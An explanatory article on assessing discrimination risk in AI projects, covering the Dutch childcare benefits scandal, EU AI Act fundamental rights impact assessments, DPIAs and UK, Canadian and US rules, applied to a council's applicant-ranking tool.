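# Assessing the risk of discrimination in AI projects: teams, records, monitoring and reporting

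## What is a discrimination risk assessment for an AI project?

A discrimination risk assessment is a structured way to find out whether an AI system will treat people worse because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability, and to decide what the organisation should do about it. Employers, banks and public authorities use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit payment. They assess these systems before putting them into use, and again while they are running.

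*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes four elements of assessing the risk of discrimination in an AI project. An organisation starting a project should involve people from several disciplines, such as computer science and law, to define the risks. It should record both the assessment and the mitigation, meaning any steps that make discrimination less likely or less harmful. It should monitor the project as it goes ahead. Often, it should also report to the public or to an oversight body, a public authority with the power to examine the system.

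Zuiderveen Borgesius argued for involving several disciplines because computer scientists who work alone end up making value-laden decisions as they build the system, and then find the risks hard to explain to senior managers. He also wanted to include people who know the sector, since a tool that selects job applicants raises different problems from one that predicts crime. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), a survey of technical, legal and social research, illustrates the same point with a hiring tool that favours young applicants. The ratio of young to old hires shows a bias in the statistical sense, but whether the bias amounts to discrimination depends on whether the job justifies a preference for the young. Judging that requires lawyers and people who know the job, as well as a statistician to calculate the ratio.

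Zuiderveen Borgesius argued less for records than for the other elements, but his account of how discrimination stays hidden gives a reason to keep them. When a bank's website refuses a customer a loan, the customer can't see why or find out whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. If the bank kept no record of what it checked, others will find this hard to establish too. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), addressed to its member states, says that organisations should document what they did against bias so that affected people, authorities and equality bodies (public institutions that work against discrimination) can have the information, particularly in legal proceedings.

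Monitoring is necessary because the world a system models changes, and the risks may change with it. Some consequences of early design choices also show up only once real people use the system. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a sunset clause for public bodies, under which they would evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results are disappointing.

He deliberately qualified his description of reporting with "often". He asked organisations, especially public ones, to consider publishing the assessment and a yearly monitoring report, but he accepted that full disclosure can leak personal data or help people game the system. Part of the case for outside scrutiny is that academic researchers and investigative journalists discovered many of the discriminatory systems in his study.

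### What counts as discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Laws differ in which characteristics they protect. The Council of Europe's 2026 list includes sex, language, religion, nationality, age, disability, sexual orientation and migrant status. An online shop that charges more to users of a particular web browser treats customers unequally, and perhaps unfairly, but browser choice is not a protected characteristic. Discrimination law therefore does not cover the practice unless browser choice correlates with a characteristic that is protected.

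Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer shows a job advertisement only to men. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius described a US tutoring company, Princeton Review, that charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service depending on where the customer lived. ProPublica journalists found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get the higher prices, regardless of income. The company probably didn't intend this, but European law judges indirect discrimination by the effect of a practice, not the intention behind it.

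US lawyers use the roughly equivalent terms "disparate treatment" for direct discrimination and "disparate impact" for indirect discrimination. The concept of indirect discrimination originated in the US, where the Supreme Court developed it in *Griggs v Duke Power* in 1971, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts.

In EU law, an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination, apart from a few narrow exceptions (a women's clothing brand may recruit only women to model its clothes), but it can defend a rule with an indirectly discriminatory effect. To do so, it must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Much of the argument in an assessment is therefore about whether the employer needs a particular criterion or could use another that does the job with less harm. There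 is no formula for deciding this, and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the standard open-ended and often difficult to apply.

A proxy is data that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. In one example, a bank trains a system on twenty years of loan records that contain nothing about skin colour. The system learns that people in one postcode often failed to repay, and the bank refuses loans there. If the postcode correlates with ethnic origin, the bank has harmed an ethnic group without holding data on ethnicity.

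Proxies usually raise the question of indirect discrimination. But according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a proxy that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, can make the case one of direct discrimination. An organisation that deletes the column for sex but keeps one for pregnancy can therefore still face a claim of direct discrimination, which the law treats more strictly.

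### How a system discriminates when nobody intends it

Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers give a computer a large set of labelled past examples, and the computer finds which features correlate with each label. For a spam filter, the examples are e-mails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". These correlations form a model that can score new cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius followed a 2016 article by the US scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in identifying where discrimination can enter this process. An organisation can also discriminate on purpose and use a well-chosen proxy to hide it, but he thought accidental indirect discrimination was probably more common.

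Discrimination can begin with the choice of what to predict, before anyone has written any code. People more or less agree on what spam is but not on what makes a good employee, so a company that wants software to find good employees has to pick something it can measure, such as sales or punctuality. If poorer people live further from the city centre, they will more often be late because of traffic or bad public transport. If people with an immigrant background are also poorer on average, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

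The labels may also reflect past prejudice. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to help sort applicants, using its staff's earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it reproduced the discrimination in those decisions.

Data can also under-represent or over-represent some groups. Boston used Street Bump, a smartphone app that recorded potholes and other road faults as volunteers drove. If people in poor neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones, the app would record fewer faults there and those neighbourhoods would get fewer repairs, though the city aimed to correct for this. If police officers pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate, they will record more crime there than elsewhere. A system trained on those records will send more officers to the same streets,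 where they will record more crime again.

Finally, the input features can act as proxies for protected characteristics. An employer who scores applicants on whether they attended a famous university may shut out groups who rarely study at one. Removing the protected characteristic from the data does not solve this, since other columns may encode the same information. In a 2009 study, researchers could predict the sexual orientation of male Facebook users from their lists of friends. Removing every correlated column makes the predictions worse, because some of those columns are relevant to the decision.

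Organisations can leave out data that might lead to discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a US company that scores job applicants for employers and excludes distance from work from the score. Distance may well help to predict who will be a successful employee, but neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up, and the company judged that scoring it could break equal-employment rules. However, the company still reported the distance to some clients, who could presumably use it as they liked. And if the score predicted punctuality, long commutes could still affect it through any other feature correlated with them. An assessment that looks only at the list of inputs would miss both problems.

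Software is not necessarily worse than the people it replaces. The medical school's program was about as biased as its admissions staff. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that whether a system looks acceptable depends on whether it is compared with real human decisions or with those of an ideal world. A team that does not say which comparison it is making can reach almost any conclusion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

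A well-documented example of what an assessment should catch comes from the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who also handle childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" to flag applications likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, largely from official documents. The developers compared correct and incorrect past applications. The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to a risk score. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent but was not told why the score was high. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher.

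The authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected, and a missing signature or late payment could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that, on average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face supervisory action. The gap was much wider for some measures. In 2014, parents of foreign descent were about eight times as likely to face further checks, according to Dutch News' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022). IAPP's *Dutch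 DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for its handling of dual-nationality data, which the authority called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper".

Amnesty International found that the authorities had not assessed the human rights risks before they used the model. A lawyer reviewing the risk factors for such an assessment would almost certainly have noticed citizenship. But the government might have disputed the lawyer's objection, since it was still arguing in 2021 that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, a defence that Amnesty rejected.

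Amnesty did not blame the model for all the harm. Much of the financial ruin came from the repayment rules, which a review of the algorithm alone would not have addressed. Four government advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but those responsible took years to acknowledge the damage. In May 2026, a state commission against discrimination and racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

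### From environmental statements to algorithms

People were assessing the effects of projects before going ahead with them long before they worried about AI. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement, which evaluates how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". Comparable assessments exist for privacy and for human rights. EU law also requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they process personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that a DPIA should also cover the risk of discrimination.

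In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published a version for software that public agencies use to make decisions. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed five elements:

- The agency assesses its own existing and planned systems for effects on fairness and bias.
- Outside researchers get a way to review the systems over time.
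- The agency tells the public about a system, and about its own assessment, before acquiring it.
- The public can comment.
- People can challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use, in court if necessary.

They put great weight on assessing a system before the agency signs a contract, when it can still demand access to the system or walk away. They also wanted the assessment to cover systems that agencies acquire in other ways, citing the data company Palantir, which supplied its software to the New Orleans police for free and so drew less attention from the city council. They wanted agencies to define a "system" to include the people who feed it data and act on its results, as well as its code. The Dutch case supports this broader definition.

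They criticised the DPIA because organisations do not have to share it with the public and it has no built-in review by outside researchers. They warned that, without oversight, agencies could treat an assessment as a box to tick and forget. They also wrote that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, though the process had reportedly made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and kept the public informed.

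Zuiderveen Borgesius cited the AI Now work later the same year but proposed a less demanding version. He thought it "useful" to involve civil society groups and people whom the system might affect, but gave them no right to contest the result. He also cautioned that European countries could take inspiration from a US method but could not simply apply it, because their legal systems differ, and he concluded that no impact assessment method specific to AI yet existed. Several now do. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes one of them, the checklist-style assessment that Canada requires of government agencies that use algorithms.

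The Council of Europe has since taken up most of his advice. In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, a report for its Parliamentary Assembly, Lacroix (2020) called for interdisciplinary teams, tests before and after deployment, and a public register of the systems that authorities use. In the 2026 Recommendation, the Council of Europe asks member states to introduce human rights assessments, with specific attention to equality, both before deployment and repeatedly afterwards. The Recommendation is not binding, but some assessments are now a legal duty under other rules, including the EU's AI Act.

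For example, a city council might receive more job applications than its recruiters can read carefully, and plan to buy a tool to help. A software company, the provider, has trained the tool on the council's past decisions about whom to invite for interview. The tool would rank new applications, and the council's recruiters would still choose whom to interview. The council would be the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

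## When does the law require an assessment, and what must it contain?

Whether the council has to assess its hiring tool depends on where the council is and when it starts using the tool. In the EU it almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already, and from 2 December 2027 it will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the EU's AI Act. A British council has a general duty to consider equality, and the courts have applied that duty to bought-in software. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a law with a detailed duty to assess, but in 2026 it replaced that law with one that has no such duty.

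### Who must carry out an FRIA

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, before they first use it. "High-risk" here means the system belongs to a category listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing, credit scoring or public benefits. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, although Annex III lists it.

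The duty falls on three kinds of deployer:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance

The explanatory text of the EU AI Act (2024) gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private organisations may provide (Recital 96).

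Most private employers fit none of these descriptions. A supermarket chain that used the council's ranking tool would not need an FRIA, even if it ranked far more applicants than the council. It would still have a deployer's other duties under the Act and be subject to discrimination law. Recital 96 gives no reason for leaving such employers out.

For public bodies and providers of public services, the duty depends on the type of organisation, not on what it does with the system. Read literally, Article 27 covers a private hospital that ranks applications for nursing jobs. It doesn't cover a bank that ranks applications for branch jobs, though the bank does need an FRIA for the system that scores its loan customers. The Dutch tax authorities' risk model would fall under Article 27 today, because a public body used it to check claims for a public benefit.

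The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### The six items, applied to the council's tool

Article 27 sets out six things that the assessment must contain. For the council, they would look roughly like this:

- **The process in which the deployer will use the system.** The council would explain that the tool ranks applications and that recruiters then choose whom to interview. The use has to match the purpose for which the provider intends the tool. If the provider sells it for ranking applicants, the council can't also use it to pick staff for redundancy.
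- **How long and how often the deployer will use it.** The council would need to decide whether to run the tool for every vacancy or only for those that attract more applications than its recruiters can read.
- **The people and groups likely to be affected "in the specific context".** "Job applicants" would be too broad an answer. The council would have to consider who applies to it, for which jobs, and which protected groups are among them.
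- **The specific risks of harm to those groups.** The council must take into account what the provider has told it about the system. One risk is plain from the start: the provider trained the tool on the council's past decisions, so the tool may repeat any prejudice in them, as the British medical school's program did.
- **Human oversight.** The council would describe what its recruiters do with the ranking, following the provider's instructions for use. A recruiter who reads only the top of the list isn't overseeing what happens to everyone else.
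- **What the deployer will do if the risks materialise.** This includes internal governance and complaints. The council would name someone with the power to suspend the tool and explain how a rejected applicant can complain.

A council could answer all six items truthfully and still go ahead with a tool that discriminates. Article 27 does not require the deployer to test the system or to meet any measure of fairness, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the project. Those limits have to come from discrimination law, which applies whether or not the council has done its FRIA. The last item also concerns responding to harm more than preventing it.

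Article 27 also does not require the deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96 suggests that deployers, particularly in the public sector, "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but recitals only help to interpret the law and do not create duties.

Article 27 applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an FRIA it has already done or on an assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information when it considers that any of the six items has changed, so it judges for itself when its assessment is out of date. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

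### The Commission's draft form

Deployers will have to submit these results on a standard form. The Commission's AI Office drafted it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the Commission published the draft on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form is a questionnaire that follows the order of the six items. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need an FRIA, when they should do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

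Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the form on one of their own systems, and asked them to volunteer by 4 December 2026. The form will be compulsory once it is final, and the Commission plans a version that deployers can fill in online.

The form may matter more than it appears to, because Article 27 is short and many deployers will probably treat answering the form's questions as their whole duty. If a question invites a general answer about "risks to equality", the authorities will get general answers. The trial could show whether deployers describe specific groups and harms when they complete the form for a real system.

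### How the FRIA fits with the DPIA and the provider's duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has required DPIAs for high-risk processing since 2018. One example in Article 35 is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions significantly affecting them. A tool that ranks job applicants fits that description. The supermarket would therefore need a DPIA, even though it does not need an FRIA.

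A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to deal with them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Under Article 27, by contrast, the deployer tells the market surveillance authority what it found but does not have to wait for an answer.

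Article 9 of the AI Act separately requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the AI system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must then take measures against those risks, test the AI system, and judge that the residual risk (the risk that remains after these measures) is acceptable.

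| | DPIA | FRIA | Provider's risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 | AI Act, Article 9 |
| Who does it | The organisation that decides how and why to process the data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users in credit and insurance | The provider of any high-risk system |
| When | Before the processing starts | Before first use, with updates | Throughout the life of the system |
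| Which risks | Risks to people from the processing of their data | Risks to fundamental rights from this deployer's use | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| If serious risk remains | Consult the data protection authority first | No specific consequence in Article 27 | Reduce it until the residual risk is acceptable |

The council has to repeat work that the provider has already done because, according to Recital 93, deployers are "best placed to understand" how they will use a system in practice, and so can spot risks that the developers did not foresee. For example, even if the provider knows that its tool ranks people with career breaks lower, only the council knows whether a particular job attracts many parents returning to work.

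The overlap between the FRIA and the DPIA is harder to defend, and the EU has tried to reduce it. The 2024 wording of Article 27 required an FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations, but did not explain how. The current wording lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The council could therefore describe the tool and its data once, but it would still have to consider harms that don't arise from the data processing itself, such as those caused by how recruiters act on a low ranking.

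If the council starts using the tool in the spring of 2027, only the DPIA will be compulsory at that point. It would be sensible to answer the six questions anyway, because the council can still negotiate with the provider before it signs the contract.

### What the Council of Europe recommends

The Council of Europe's non-binding Recommendation of 4 March 2026 goes further than Article 27. Governments are supposed to review their progress regularly and inform the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the text.

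The Council of Europe recommends that both providers and deployers carry out human rights assessments, with no exception for private employers. It accepts that the effort should vary with the risk of discrimination, which it calls a "graduated and differentiated approach". It also recommends that governments strongly encourage continuous testing, start work on standards for discrimination audits, and consider certification schemes.

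In a discrimination case, the person complaining usually has to produce some evidence first. The Council of Europe proposes that governments apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, notably where someone alleges that the provider or deployer took no preventive measures against bias. An employer with no assessment to show might then have to prove that its tool did not discriminate, which would give organisations a strong reason to assess even without a direct duty to do so.

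The preamble also includes a warning that a system can comply with all AI-specific law and still discriminate when an organisation uses it, so the AI Act is not a complete checklist.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK has no equivalent of Article 27, but it has kept the DPIA. In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they carry out their functions. Section 149 doesn't mention AI or prescribe a form of assessment, so it was unclear how much an authority had to find out about software that somebody else had built.

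The Court of Appeal addressed this in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* in August 2020. South Wales Police had been using live facial recognition in public places, scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with a watchlist of people the force was looking for. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged this, arguing in part that such software can make more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, and that the force had not looked into the possibility.

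The force had written an equality impact assessment before the trial began, but it had never checked the software for racial or sex bias, either itself or through independent verification. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, because a public authority cannot delegate its equality duty. The force also pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, because people also make mistakes.

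The court ruled that the force broke the law by failing to make reasonable enquiries about bias, though it did not find that the software was biased. It also found that the force's DPIA had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights.

A British council buying the applicant-ranking tool would be in a similar position to the police. It could not rely on the provider's assurance that the tool is fair, or on recruiters making the final choice. *Bridges* does not settle how much checking is enough, and a small council might struggle to do any without the provider's cooperation. The council could address this by making that cooperation a condition of the contract.

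Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is more specific. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into operation, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, and systems with higher scores need stricter safeguards. Departments must also test for unintended bias before launch.

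The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department must still complete the assessment when a person makes the final decision. But the directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute. It binds federal departments but not private companies, provinces or cities, so a Canadian city council could use the hiring tool without completing the federal assessment.

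### Colorado's assessment duty and its repeal

Colorado went further than the EU in one respect, because its law covered ordinary private employers. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They would have needed a risk management programme. They would also have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within ninety days of any substantial modification becoming available. Each assessment had to include, as far as the deployer could reasonably know:

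- the purpose, intended uses, context and benefits of the system
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the types of data that go into the system, and what comes out
- the types of data the deployer had used to customise it
- the measures used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations
- what the deployer did to be open about the system, including telling people that it was in use
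- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

Unlike Article 27, this list explicitly mentions discrimination, and it covers both what the deployer has already done about the risk and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. Deployers also had to check every year that the system was not discriminating, and to tell the state's attorney general within ninety days if they discovered that it had.

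If the attorney general sued a deployer that had complied, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees were exempt from the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not having trained the system on their own data.

The duties were due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to growing concern about overregulation, which had led the state to set up a bipartisan committee. The committee recommended most of what became the new law.

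The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the old law's requirements for an impact assessment, a yearly check for discrimination, a risk management programme and reasonable care. It also removes the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the bill the same way, and counts the duty of care, the programme and the yearly assessment among the old law's "most burdensome compliance obligations".

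The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and mainly requires disclosure. Developers must tell deployers about known risks, limitations and inappropriate uses. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, deployers have thirty days to explain the part the tool played, and the person can then request a human review. Both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

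Employers in Colorado still have reasons to assess their tools. The state's anti-discrimination law continues to apply, and courts hearing cases about these tools will divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. A contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void. But an employer that assesses its tool no longer gets the presumption in its favour, and complying with the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim.

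### California's privacy rules

California does require assessments, but under its consumer privacy law. The state's privacy agency won final approval for its regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, with some duties phased in over several years (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*). A business must assess the risks before it processes personal information in a way that "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy" (quoted in JD Supra, *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*). One trigger is using automated technology to make a "significant decision" about someone, which includes decisions about hiring (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, 2025).

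The agency narrowed its plans considerably. According to Faegre Drinker, it simplified the definition of automated decision-making technology in May 2025 after broad criticism. The final definition covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters review the applications and make up their own minds may therefore not need an assessment on this ground. In the EU, a tool that only ranks applicants is still high-risk.

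According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, businesses must regularly submit information about their assessments to the agency and hand over the full reports if the agency or the attorney general demands them. The rules apply to businesses, so a city council in California does not have to follow them.

### The US federal position

No federal statute requires private employers in the US to assess an AI hiring tool before using it. Their main reason to do so has been Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which can make them liable for disparate impact. An employer that might have to defend a tool in court has good reason to check first whether it disadvantages a protected group and whether it measures something the job requires.

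The federal government has been withdrawing from this area since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

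On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary, claimants should instead have to show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less inequality. The employer would only need to show that its practice is reasonable, useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. This would be very difficult for someone rejected by an AI tool, who would have to show how a system they have never seen caused the result and then propose a better one.

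Other parts of the government have made or proposed similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The housing department has proposed removing some of its disparate-impact rules, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

Disparate-impact law still exists. The opinion does not have the legal weight of a court ruling, as CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* notes, but it will probably make it harder for employees to succeed with complaints to the EEOC. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that Title VII has not changed and that private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it.

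Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have set out how employers can demonstrate that a test with unequal results is nevertheless related to the job. The EEOC is preparing to rescind its part of the guidelines. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Ogletree Deakins warns that rescission would remove a safe harbour for employers while leaving their liability in place.

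### Should assessments be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to assess is that the people a system harms, like the bank's refused customer, are badly placed to discover the harm. Colorado's new law doesn't solve this problem, because its explanations cover the tool's role in a single decision and not how the tool treats women or older people in general. A duty to assess requires the organisation that has the records to do the work, before anyone has lost a job or a benefit.

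Compulsory assessment also gives buyers more bargaining power. South Wales Police could not get the manufacturer's training data. But if every public body in a market must answer questions about bias before it can use a product, a provider that refuses to help will lose sales.

Critics object to the cost of assessments, which was partly why Colorado changed course. California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), opposed that state's draft rules, arguing among other things that they conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Lawmakers have reduced the burden in several ways. Colorado's 2024 act exempted some small deployers, allowed one assessment to cover a set of comparable systems, and accepted a similar assessment done under another law. The EU allows deployers to reuse earlier work, including the provider's assessment, and will supply a form. Relying on the provider's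 assessment is the cheapest of these options but also the riskiest, because it leaves out the local knowledge that justified a separate assessment by the deployer.

The cost objection is more persuasive for a firm that hires five people a year than for one that sorts thousands of applications by machine. It is therefore a good argument for exemptions, but a weaker one for abolishing the duty, as Colorado did. The EU's distinction between public and private employers also looks odd given this difference in scale, since a village council may need an FRIA when a multinational does not.

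A related complaint is that the duties are vague. Nobody can be certain in advance what "reasonable care" requires or how specific a "specific risk of harm" must be. Some vagueness is unavoidable because discrimination law itself depends on open standards, such as whether a practice is "appropriate and necessary", and an assessment cannot be more exact than the law it helps an organisation follow. A standard form can settle what the deployer must write down, but not how much risk is too much. Colorado's replacement law is also vague. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, a test that Holland & Knight consider more precise than the old one. But it defines this partly by whether the output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor, and lets the attorney general clarify the rest.

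The Justice Department objects to disparate-impact liability on grounds of fairness. It argues that when employers can be liable for unequal outcomes, they come under pressure to hire by race to even out the numbers. The argument is also relevant to assessments, because an assessment that compares groups may produce the figures that worry an employer.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, sees the law differently. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" On this view, an employer can keep a tool with unequal results if it measures what the job requires. European law treats indirect discrimination the same way, and neither Article 27 nor Colorado's 2024 act required equal outcomes. This view doesn't fully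 answer the Justice Department's concern, because a nervous employer may find it cheaper to equalize the results than to prove that its test is valid. An assessment can reduce that temptation if it examines what the tool measures as carefully as it examines who passes.

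## Who should take part, and what does each person contribute?

Article 27 specifies what the council's assessment must contain but not who should write it. ENNHRI, a network of nearly fifty European human rights institutions, wanted someone with expertise in fundamental rights to inform every assessment, and ideally an interdisciplinary team for systems that are complex or could have a high impact. Before the Commission drafted the form, ENNHRI warned against giving it to the data protection officer, which would be the quickest option because that officer already handles the DPIA. Data protection officers know how organisations misuse personal data, but an FRIA has to cover all fundamental rights.

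One person would struggle even to settle what the council's tool should rank applicants on.

### What is a good applicant?

A data scientist would examine the labels used to train the tool. The provider took these from the council's past decisions, so a "good applicant" is someone the council's recruiters would probably have invited to interview. That may have little to do with who can do the job. The council could ask for a label closer to what it wants, such as a good appraisal after a year. But it has appraisals only for the people it hired, so it can't tell from the data how the people it turned away would have done.

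A discrimination lawyer would ask whether the council could defend the label. Suppose the council defines good applicants as those who stay at least two years. If women leave sooner on average, perhaps because more of them care for relatives, ranking applicants on expected length of service will put women at a disadvantage. The council would have to show a legitimate reason for wanting long service, and that ranking people this way is appropriate and necessary. It might be able to do so for a job that takes a year to learn, but would be unlikely to for a six-month contract.

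The recruiters know what the jobs involve. They may say that a good housing officer can calm an angry tenant, a skill that application forms don't record. The data scientist can offer only a rough substitute for it, such as years of customer service work, and the lawyer has to ask whom that substitute would exclude. The group may need to repeat these steps several times for a single type of job.

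For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on public sector machine learning systems, in areas such as tax, policing and child protection, in five OECD countries other than the US. One interviewee, who led modelling at a justice ministry, wanted to predict who would reoffend but had data only on convictions. If police and courts convict members of some racial groups more readily, a model trained on convictions will overstate how often those groups offend. A senior academic had asked why the ministry did not use race as an input, since it predicted so well. The modeller left race out on ethical grounds, but the model was still predicting convictions rather than reoffending.

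These interviews took place in late 2016. The interviewer took notes because many public bodies do not allow recordings. Veale and colleagues sought a varied sample rather than a representative one, so their examples show how things go wrong but not how often they do.

### What each person sees and should decide

Data scientists know which conclusions the data can support. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system that predicted where cars would crash. Senior managers were impressed because it seemed almost 100% accurate, but crashes are so rare that a model predicting none would nearly always be right. When this system did predict a crash, it was right only one time in five. Something similar could happen at the council. If recruiters turn down most applicants, a tool that turned down everyone would usually agree with them. Data scientists should decide how to build and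 test the system, and they should have the right to report that a question cannot be answered from the data.

They can easily miss how the data came about. The same modeller was trying to predict human trafficking, for which the police had very few reports. After someone in intelligence followed up a tip about car washes, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller could understand this only by knowing about the tip, and found it hard to explain to superiors.

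A council that buys an AI tool may have no data scientist of its own. An official at one tax agency worried that a large supplier was selling models trained elsewhere to a less well-resourced European country, which did not seem ready to pay for staff who could understand or adapt them. The supplier's experts can't fully replace in-house staff, because they have a product to sell.

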